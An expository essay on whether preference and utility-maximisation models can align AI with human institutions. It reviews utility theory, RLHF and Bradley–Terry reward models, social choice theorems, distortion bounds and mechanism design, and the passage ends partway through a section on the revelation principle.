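# Can preference or utility maximisation models support the alignment of AI with human institutions?

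## What preference models say, and what aligning AI with institutions would require

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably act in accordance with what people value. Much of this research uses a model from economics in which a person ranks the possible outcomes and chooses the best one available. Economists have used the same model to design markets, school admissions and voting rules. AI systems now act inside companies, courts, schools and government offices, which have their own rules and customs. Researchers disagree about whether individual rankings are enough to align AI with these institutions.

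In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the dominant approach "preferentist", a word they take from the philosophy of welfare. A preferentist model represents what people care about only as preferences or utilities. It does not represent their reasons, or what an act means to the people around them.

### Rankings, utilities and choices

A preference relation is a ranking of alternatives. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce it as the answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, a person answers that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. Her answers form a preference relation if they are complete, meaning she can compare any two alternatives, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good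 as z. The relation contains only the order of the alternatives, so "I love a and hate b" becomes "a above b".

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative, with higher numbers for more preferred alternatives. For example, a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit prefers a full refund to half, and half to nothing. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, as do 10, 4 and 0, or any other numbers in descending order. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that utility in this sense only marks an alternative's place in a ranking, and that a utility maximiser is someone who does what she most prefers. Utility here does not mean pleasure or usefulness.

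A utility function can represent a ranking of a finite set of alternatives exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function by constructing one. They assign 1 to the least preferred alternatives, set those aside, assign 2 to the least preferred of the rest, and continue until none are left. The converse holds because any two numbers can be compared and their ordering is transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states the same result for countable sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

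Larger sets also require continuity, which means that a small enough change in an alternative never reverses a strict preference. A buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties violates this condition. If both features vary continuously, no utility function can represent her preferences. A legal order that puts one right above any amount of money ranks alternatives in the same way. This limit matters less in practice, because the recipe also works for strict priorities when there are finitely many cases.

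Transitivity causes more trouble. Osborne and Rubinstein report a questionnaire that used 36 questions to compare nine holiday packages, two at a time. Only 15% of about 1,300 respondents never violated transitivity. Nine packages form 84 sets of three, and the median respondent answered inconsistently on 6 of them. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent about a single weekend in Paris that appeared twice, with the same hotel, food and price listed in a different order. The questionnaire was long and tiring by design, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that people who see such inconsistencies in their own answers tend to be embarrassed and revise them.

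When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking of them is not enough to determine a choice. Suppose the tenant can settle for half the deposit or go to court, where she has a 60% chance of a full refund and a 40% chance of nothing. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a full refund has a utility of 10, half the deposit 7 and nothing 0, going to court has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 7, so she settles. If half the deposit has a utility of 4 instead, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but she sues because 6 is more than 4.

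In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found how to choose between such sets of numbers by asking people about gambles. If the tenant is indifferent between getting half the deposit for certain and a 70% chance of getting all of it, then half is worth 7 on a scale where nothing is 0 and the whole deposit is 10. Buchak explains their theorem in *Decision Theory*. If a person's preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles as she does, and this function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. She need not know the function or calculate with it.

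A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from an agent's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not go that far, but they still use the method to derive rankings from behaviour. The method requires consistent choices. Someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y over X on another occasion.

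Choices also depend on beliefs, so a diner who misreads the menu reveals little about her tastes. The observer must also assume something about mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same record of choices fits both a person who pursues her preferences skilfully and a person with the opposite preferences who gets everything wrong. Favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the second.

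### Institutions and norms

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations that organises how people deal with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives governments, families, hospitals, corporations and legal systems as examples, and quotes the sociologist Jonathan Turner's definition of an institution as "a complex of positions, roles, norms and values" that organises stable patterns of activity. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* defines institutions more simply, as rules in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour, such as driving on one side of the road, that nobody gains by abandoning while everyone else keeps to it. This simpler definition suits preference models because gains are measured in utilities. Turner's definition makes norms and values part of the institution, so some of the disagreement about preference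 models comes from how institutions are defined.

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour that a community enforces, often informally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a discussion that draws on the economist Amartya Sen, gives an example of how a norm can make revealed preferences inconsistent. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If there were also an orange, she would take the apple. The first choice implies that she prefers nothing to the apple, and the second implies the opposite.

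A modeller can remove the contradiction by treating "the last apple" and "an apple with an orange beside it" as different outcomes. But Buchak explains that if the theorist may split outcomes without limit, no behaviour can violate the theory, and an observer can learn nothing from a choice in one setting about choices in a slightly different one. Most philosophers therefore want some rule about when two outcomes count as different. Under John Broome's rule, they do so only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. That rule has to come from outside the preference ranking, because somebody must decide what is worth caring about before the outcomes can be ranked.

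### Three uses of the same model

People use preference models to describe human behaviour, to set the standard that a design should meet, and to describe AI agents, and they often conflate these uses in debate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues split the preferentist approach into four claims: that people roughly maximise utility; that rational agency, including in machines, consists in maximising expected utility; that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. They describe these as a cluster of views, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

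As a description of people, the model is only as good as its predictions. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, few economists think the axioms are universally true. Some regard them as good approximations with unsystematic errors, and others use them as a point of comparison. Even behavioural economists, who study violations of the axioms, usually start from them.

Erratic behaviour does not refute a preference model used as a standard. Welfare economics, for example, aims to help people move up their own rankings. A kidney exchange may be right to match patients and donors by stated rankings even if the same patients choose inconsistently in a supermarket. Conversely, perfect predictions of an addict's purchases would not show whether a shop should make them easier. Buchak holds that argument, not observation, must settle the correct norm of rationality, though she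 adds that if people diverged wildly from the theory, that would be a reason to re-examine the norm.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI agents have preferences. Some deny it on the grounds that machines lack mental states, though they allow that a machine's behaviour can be interpreted as choice from a ranking. Functionalists, who identify mental states by the roles they play, attribute preferences to a system whenever the best theory of its behaviour needs them. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory as they become more capable. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote this finding in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and ask whether it is surprising, given how developers train the models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a useful system need not fit the theory,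 since engineers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent locally but do not add up to one utility function. An AI agent could therefore fit utility theory better or worse than any human does, but its fit would not show whether people's preferences are the right thing for it to serve.

### How preferences enter AI training

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has learned to continue text, and goes on as follows:

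1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A human rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, so that differences in score match the raters' choices.
4. They adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original.

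The third step needs a link between scores and choices, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies it. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(rater picks A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training estimates the lead from raters' choices, so if raters pick A 73 times out of 100, the best-fitting lead for that pair is about 1. The lead is the same whether one hesitant rater picks A 73% of the time or 73 raters firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B.

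Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a model in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the formula is convenient but object that it treats departures from the best choice as noise, even though psychologists have found that some are systematic. For example, people choose differently depending on how a question frames a loss.

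Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and some developers use another AI system to do the rating. An assistance game is a theoretical model of a person and a machine working together, in which the machine explicitly tries to maximise a reward function representing the person's preferences. The machine does not know this function, but learns about it from what the person does.

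Practice has also moved towards written principles. An undated working draft by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force describes a shift from preference models to methods in which a system critiques its own answers against a text, such as a constitution or a specification of the model's behaviour. Stating values in ordinary language, with no formal account of their structure, is an alternative to using preferences, but it has its own difficulties.

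To estimate how much alignment research relies on preferences, Smart and colleagues began with four papers, each with over 1,000 citations: one from 2017 on learning from human preferences, two on training helpful and harmless assistants, and one on training language models to follow instructions. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, sorted them by citations, and dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, choosing one of two answers or "not applicable".

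Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 9% based values on principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87%, and 91% did not specify which group's values they meant.

The coding is more reliable on some questions than on others. The reported average agreement between readers is around 85%, but the fifteen listed agreement rates average about 70%. Readers agreed 85.5% of the time on preferences versus principles, 75.1% on whether a paper defines value, and only 51% on whether it treats values as static or dynamic.

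The choice of seed papers matters more, because papers that cite the founding work on training from human feedback will tend to use such training. The authors themselves call the high share for utility maximisation unsurprising, since RLHF has it built in. The 82% is good evidence about the most cited papers building on RLHF up to 2024, but weak evidence about alignment research as a whole, and it mostly misses the later turn to written principles. The choice of seed papers explains the missing definitions less well, because researchers who use RLHF can still say what a value is.

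### From one user to a chain of institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that even an AI system that did exactly what its operator or user intended would not secure good results for society. Its main example is a recommender system, the software that selects what people see on a social media platform.

A user comes to the platform wanting meaningful connection with other people. The recommender cannot observe that, so its designers have it predict and raise engagement, measured by clicks, views and time spent. The company tracks daily active users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a sensible summary for the people who use it, but leaves something out. An evening when the platform helps the user arrange dinner with a friend may register as three minutes of engagement, and one when she scrolls for two hours and regrets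 it as 120. She counts as one daily active user either way, and the company sells more advertising on the second evening.

If an engineer builds a recommender that serves the user's real wish and sends her off to dinner, engagement falls. The company then sees a worse product and has a reason to replace it. The engineer's success won't last unless the company changes how it measures success or its investors change what they reward. A system that faithfully serves its operator has the opposite problem, because its pursuit of the operator's aims affects other people. Edelman and colleagues mention trading bots that obey the letter of financial regulation while violating its spirit.

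They give two more reasons why such misalignments persist. First, people can lose sight of shared goals, as when political pressure turns education policy into a contest over test scores and nobody presents voters with the aim of educating well-rounded citizens. Second, correction is slow, because legislation and regulation take years or decades while technology moves faster. They propose full-stack alignment, which means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, with the help of "thick" models that record how people justify their values.

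The recommender chain is a diagram with an accompanying argument, and it does not measure how much is lost at each step. A defender of preference models could also answer that engagement is a bad estimate of the user's utility and that the company should find a better one. The disagreement is then about whether choices alone can provide a better estimate, or whether someone must first judge which choices express what a person values.

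### Four tests for a model

Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for any model of value, which are useful tests for both preference models and their rivals. Because these tests come from critics of preference models, a fair comparison should include a fourth from economics, where the case for preference models is strongest.

One test of a model is whether it preserves what matters to people as information about them moves from a recommender to a company to a market, or from citizens to agencies. The model passes if the recipients can still tell a person's values from their habits, addictions and responses to pressure.

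A model for aligning AI with institutions needs to represent what a community expects of people in their roles, as well as what those people want. For example, a judge who steps aside from a case involving a relative is following the duties of her role, even though she may want to stay on the case to influence its outcome.

**Does it extend to new situations?** Nobody has ranked the outcomes of arrangements that do not exist yet. A reward model can score answers to prompts that no rater has seen, by generalising from answers that raters have compared. The harder requirement is that judgments about new situations follow from something people have already endorsed, so that they could check those judgments and object.

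**Does it predict behaviour under new rules?** Utilities are most useful for this, because anyone who changes an institution needs to know what people will do next. Suppose the court introduces a filing fee for the tenant with utilities of 10, 4 and 0, who was going to sue, and the fee lowers her utility by 3 whether she wins or loses. Suing is now worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−3) = 3, which is less than the 4 she gets from settling, so the model predicts that she will settle. A written statement that tenants value fairness doesn't provide such a prediction. But the calculation assumes that the fee changes only the price of going to court, not how she sees the dispute or what she thinks she owes her landlord.

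Meeting one of these tests can make another harder to meet. A preference model can accommodate any norm if the modeller redescribes the outcomes finely enough, as with the guest and the last apple, but each new description reduces what the model can predict after the rules change.

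## What theorems show about combining many people's preferences

A chatbot, like a court or a school board, serves many people who rank outcomes differently. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine their preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers already combine people's preferences, often without examining how. RLHF assumes that one true reward function lies behind all the raters' answers and treats their disagreements as noise. When the disagreements are real, fitting a single function to the answers combines the raters' preferences by a rule nobody chose.

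Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose deliberately which rule to use, who gives feedback, and what form the feedback takes. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers to factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. Relying on written principles doesn't avoid the problem, since someone must still decide who writes them and how to reconcile conflicting proposals.

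### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a three-member housing committee must pick one of three policies on disputed deposits. One member ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each member's ranking is transitive. Whichever policy the committee adopts, two members prefer the same alternative to it.

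In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every rule that turns individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a social ranking, and he set four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The social ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

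Only a dictatorship meets all four. Under such a rule there is one person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else wants.

Every way out gives up a condition. If the alternatives lie along a line, like budgets from small to large, and people like an amount less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycles. But then the rule works only for some combinations of rankings. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that in general, avoiding dictators and vetoes means relaxing independence. Many rules do so, and they disagree. Their example has 23 voters:

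| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a last. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, puts B first. These three well-known methods pick three different winners, so the voters' rankings don't settle what the group prefers until someone chooses a rule.

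A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each answer one score. In the housing committee, each policy beats the next with two thirds of the votes, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. These three leads add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three policies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

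Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, found that a more detailed representation of the answers improves the reward model's fit by letting it tell more answers apart, but also exposes more cycles in people's preferences that no scores can match. In their experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

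### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

Arrow allowed a rule to use only the order in which people rank alternatives. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi started instead from preferences over gambles. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences all obey the expected-utility axioms, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify judging AI systems by such sums.

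The assumption about indifference implies that society's utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. A coin flip between two outcomes gives each person the average of her utilities for those outcomes, and it must also give society the average of its two utilities. A formula that always preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, possibly plus a constant.

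The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying all of a tenant's utilities by ten does not change her preferences, but it makes her count ten times as much in an equally weighted sum. Someone has to decide how a unit of her utility compares with a unit of her landlord's. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if a rule may use such utilities but may not compare them between people.

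Critics have also attacked the assumption that society should obey the expected-utility axioms. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, an equally weighted sum of utilities gives the same score to choosing one of them and to tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry about unequal outcomes. If one answer is worth 2 to every user and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, the averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

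RLHF does not collect the data that Harsanyi's argument requires. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) appeals to his theorem to justify adding utilities, but notes that its own utilities are for definite outcomes, while the theorem uses utilities for gambles. Raters compare individual answers, not gambles over answers. Their comparisons show how reliably they pick one answer over another, which may differ from how much they would risk to get the one they prefer.

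### Sen's liberal paradox

A sum of people's utilities with positive weights always ranks one option above another when everyone prefers it. In 1970 Sen showed that even the modest requirement to follow unanimous preferences can conflict with individual rights. His example concerns two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. One man, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the other man read it. The other, whom Sen called lewd, would most like the prude to read it, would next choose to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

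If each man decides what he himself reads, the prude leaves the book unread and the lewd man reads it. Society therefore ranks "the lewd man reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so respecting their unanimous preference turns the ranking into a cycle.

Sen's proof does not use the independence condition. It assumes that the rule handles any combination of preferences, that at least two people each have the final say over one private choice, that society follows unanimous preferences, and that social preferences contain no cycles. Many who want to keep the rights weaken the unanimity condition, arguing that the prude's wishes about another man's reading should not count. But discounting those wishes requires knowing what they are about and why he has them, and his ranking shows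 only that he prefers one outcome to another. Laws on privacy and medical consent routinely separate decisions that are a person's own from those in which others have a say.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

Halpern and colleagues explain that RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model implicitly ranks answers by their Borda scores. For a single prompt, the Borda score of answer y is the share of raters who prefer y to another candidate answer z, averaged over random draws of z. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each answer.

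The main step of the proof is to look at the best-fitting rewards, where no small change in the reward r(y) can reduce the error. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives, for every answer y,

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The left side is the win rate raters produced, and the right side is the win rate the model predicts. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

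The Borda winner can lose to another answer in a straight vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks the answer she ranks higher. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin. The Borda points are

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

so B comes out on top. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

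B's win may or may not be a mistake. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last, and a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers. Its critics reply that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. It is harder to defend how casually developers can switch between the two outcomes. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. This looks like removing noise, but it amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, and it changes the winner from B to A.

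Training the language model can magnify the result. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), where k sets how strongly the developers favour high-reward answers. With k = 5, B's reward lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds of the model giving B rather than A by about 4.6.

### Near-duplicate answers

In the example, every rater ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Without C, raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, and A gets the higher reward. When C is added, B gets the higher reward, even though no rater has changed their ranking of A and B. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition.

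Near-identical candidates are uncommon in elections, but language models often produce near-identical answers because they tend to give the same few answers in different words. The number of copies depends on how developers sample and filter the answers. When two answers are compared, copies of a third also matter, because they favour whichever of the two beats the third more often.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others. It weights each candidate by the share of the space of possible answers closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split a share. The guarantee assumes that small changes to an answer have small effects on raters' choices, so it does not cover a paraphrase like C, which sits next to B but always loses to it. Developers must also decide how to measure closeness, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can be close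 by one measure and opposite in meaning.

### When a reward model overrides everyone

If every rater prefers one answer to another, a Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher. Real reward models can fail to do so, because they compute all rewards from one set of parameters and cannot adjust each answer's reward separately.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using a case with only one rater. Suppose she values one feature of an answer at 0.5 per unit and another at 1. Answers A, B and C have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), so they are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to her, and she ranks C above B. A reward model with a limited total weight puts nearly all of it on the first feature, because that feature separates A from both B and C. The model then wrongly ranks B above C. When several raters disagree, their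 conflicting comparisons limit the weights in a similar way, even if the developers set no limit.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters and show that an answer can receive a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. More flexible reward models can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Linear reward models agree with unanimous preferences if the data is changed so that comparisons cover all directions evenly and the two answers in each comparison differ by the same amount. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, and even with such data the reward model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

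Kim et al. (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead change the training method so that it respects unanimous preferences, gives groups influence in proportion to their size, and limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

We can use conditions like unanimity to check whether a method can fail, but not to measure how much utility users lose when it does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could give users by the average utility that the trained model gives them, and distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

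In their model, each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. The probability that she picks one answer over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β, so a higher β means she more reliably picks the answer with higher utility. At β = 5, she picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, but an answer worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 only 62% of the time.

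Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes one comparison, however many users there are. To see why, take β = 5 and a long list of answers, one of which is special. To about 2.5% of users the special answer is worth 1 and the others nothing. To everyone else the special answer is worth nothing and each of the others 0.01. The strong preference of the few and the faint preference of the many cancel out, so the special answer wins half its comparisons. So does every other answer. The data look like coin flips, and no method can find the special answer except by luck, although its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other. Making the faint preference ever fainter gives the general lower bound:

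distortion ≥ (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

At β = 5 this is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or about 2.53. At β = 1 it is 1.08, and at β = 10 it is 5. More reliable choosers make the problem worse, because someone who always picks the better answer reveals the order of her preferences but not their strength.

Collecting more information about each person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about the raters can bring sizeable improvements. However, extra comparisons do not automatically improve RLHF. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to it when each user makes several comparisons.

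Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound. Developers train a language model, without a reward model, so that on average raters prefer its answers to those of any permitted rival at least half the time. In the housing committee's cycle, such a model would recommend each policy a third of the time. In the example with 60% and 40% of raters, it would always give answer A.

The proof compares the Nash model with the model that has the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half of these comparisons. Gölz and colleagues then bound the curve that links utility to choices by straight lines, which gives

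0 ≤ win rate − ½ ≤ β × (¼ × U(Nash) − s × U(best)),

where U is average utility and s = (1 / (1 + e^−β) − ½) / β. Rearranging, U(best) / U(Nash) is at most 1 / (4s), which equals the lower bound above.

RLHF does worse, particularly when training has to keep the language model close to the original, as it usually does.

| | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on how far training moves the model | At least about β when β is large; at most the square of the lower bound, or 6.4 at β = 5 | Equal to the lower bound, 2.53 at β = 5 |
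| Training must stay close to the original model | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit for some ways of pairing answers | At most the lower bound, 2.53 at β = 5 |

The exponential loss comes from an example with three answers. Nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that most users love but the original model almost never gives. Most users also like answer a slightly and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of that minority, so it gets a higher reward than a. Training cannot make c common without moving too far from the original model, so it chooses between a and b. It wrongly favours b, which gives most users nothing.

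In 2026 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, replied that RLHF is a decent method for raising average utility. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers that the original model gives. Its result for RLHF has these conditions:

- The developers clip rewards, which means that they restrict them to a fixed range.
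- Users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The mismatch has a limit B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the original model.

Distortion then grows in proportion to β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, in what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime for how strongly training holds the model near the original. With no mismatch, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the slowest growth possible. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

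Developers come close to the favourable case when they ask raters to compare the original model's own answers, but may not when they reuse comparisons of other models' answers. The exponential result is therefore best read as a warning about training data, though a constant factor can still matter when the unavoidable loss is already 2.5.

### Groups and limits on harm

A system can do well on average and still serve some users badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single system that can answer members of different groups differently. They prove that it approaches the lower bound for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap and each user makes only one comparison.

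They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Simulated raters always picked the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which the theoretical bound on distortion is infinite. The worst-off group still had an average distortion of only 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Learning one policy for everybody raised overall welfare but left several groups worse off than random serving did. The low figures also suggest that distortion in real populations can be far below the worst case, though four coffees are a narrow test. The method's guarantee covers only the groups specified when it is applied.

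Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build limits on harm directly into the objective. They describe a deployed system by an impact vector, which records how far its decisions raise or lower each feature of the outcomes compared with choosing at random. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of features, her welfare is the same weighted sum of the impacts. Suppose one person weights two features 3 and 1, and another weights them −1 and 2. A system with impacts (0.3, 0.1) gives them welfare of 1.0 and −0.1, while one with impacts (0.2, 0.1) gives them 0.7 and 0.

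The first system has the higher total, but it leaves one person worse off than random choice would. Requiring that nobody's welfare fall below zero would rule this out. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best system under such limits is a standard optimisation problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The method depends on choosing features that capture what people care about, because it measures welfare only by those features.

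### What the theorems take as given

These results are useful to anyone who already has the right preferences to combine. A developer can learn from them that a paraphrase might decide which answer wins, that a dataset is risky for RLHF, or that Nash learning has a better guarantee. Some also include a fix. But they all start from a set of rankings or utilities, and none tests whether that set represents what people value.

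The user of the recommender system scrolls for two hours and regrets it. A method that inferred her utilities from her choices and had a distortion of 1 would give her as much scrolling as possible. Better evidence of her utility might fix this, but the theorems do not show which evidence is better. Conitzer and colleagues ask how raters' judgments relate to their actual preferences.

The theorems also hold regardless of where a ranking comes from. Hollender and Kraiczy could replace human raters with principles such as helpfulness because their proofs need only voters who rank answers. The same proofs would hold if one of those voters were a judge's duty to step aside from a relative's case, but the other voters could then outvote that duty. To prevent that, someone has to treat the duty as a constraint on the result, like a limit on harm in the impact vector, and justify it with reasons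 that the rankings do not contain.

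## What theorems show about rules and incentives

A rule for combining preferences can use only what people report, and people sometimes gain by lying. Mechanism design is the mathematical study of rules that lead self-interested agents with private information to a desired outcome. Researchers model each person as a utility maximiser and predict what she will do under a given rule. Preference models should be best at this kind of prediction.

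### Honest bidding in a second-price auction

Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Chloe. The seller doesn't know these values but wants the painting to go to whoever values it most. If the highest bidder pays her own bid, Ana would like to bid just over 7, but she has to guess what Ben will offer, and if she guesses too low he wins.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Ana wins, pays 7 and gains 3. She can't do better, because any bid above 7 gets her the painting at the same price and any bid below 7 loses it. Ben can win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for a painting worth 7 to him.

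An honest bid is best whatever the others bid. Ana's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. She wants to win exactly when the highest rival bid is below her value, and an honest bid wins in exactly those cases. The economist William Vickrey published this analysis in 1961. It assumes that bidders care only about the painting and their own money. If Ben enjoys making Ana pay more, he may bid 9.

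### The revelation principle and two limits

According to the revelation principle, if any rule produces an outcome in equilibrium, a rule under which people honestly report their private information can produce it too.

The auction in which the winner pays her own bid shows why. Suppose each bidder thinks the others' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. If the others bid two thirds of their values, each bidder does best to do the same, so Ana bids 6.67. The auctioneer could instead ask for everyone's values and promise to enter a bid of two thirds of each. Ana now has no reason to lie, because the auctioneer already lowers her bid by as much as she would have. The same approach works for any rule, so a theorist who wants to show that no rule can achieve some goal only needs to check the rules that give people no reason to lie.

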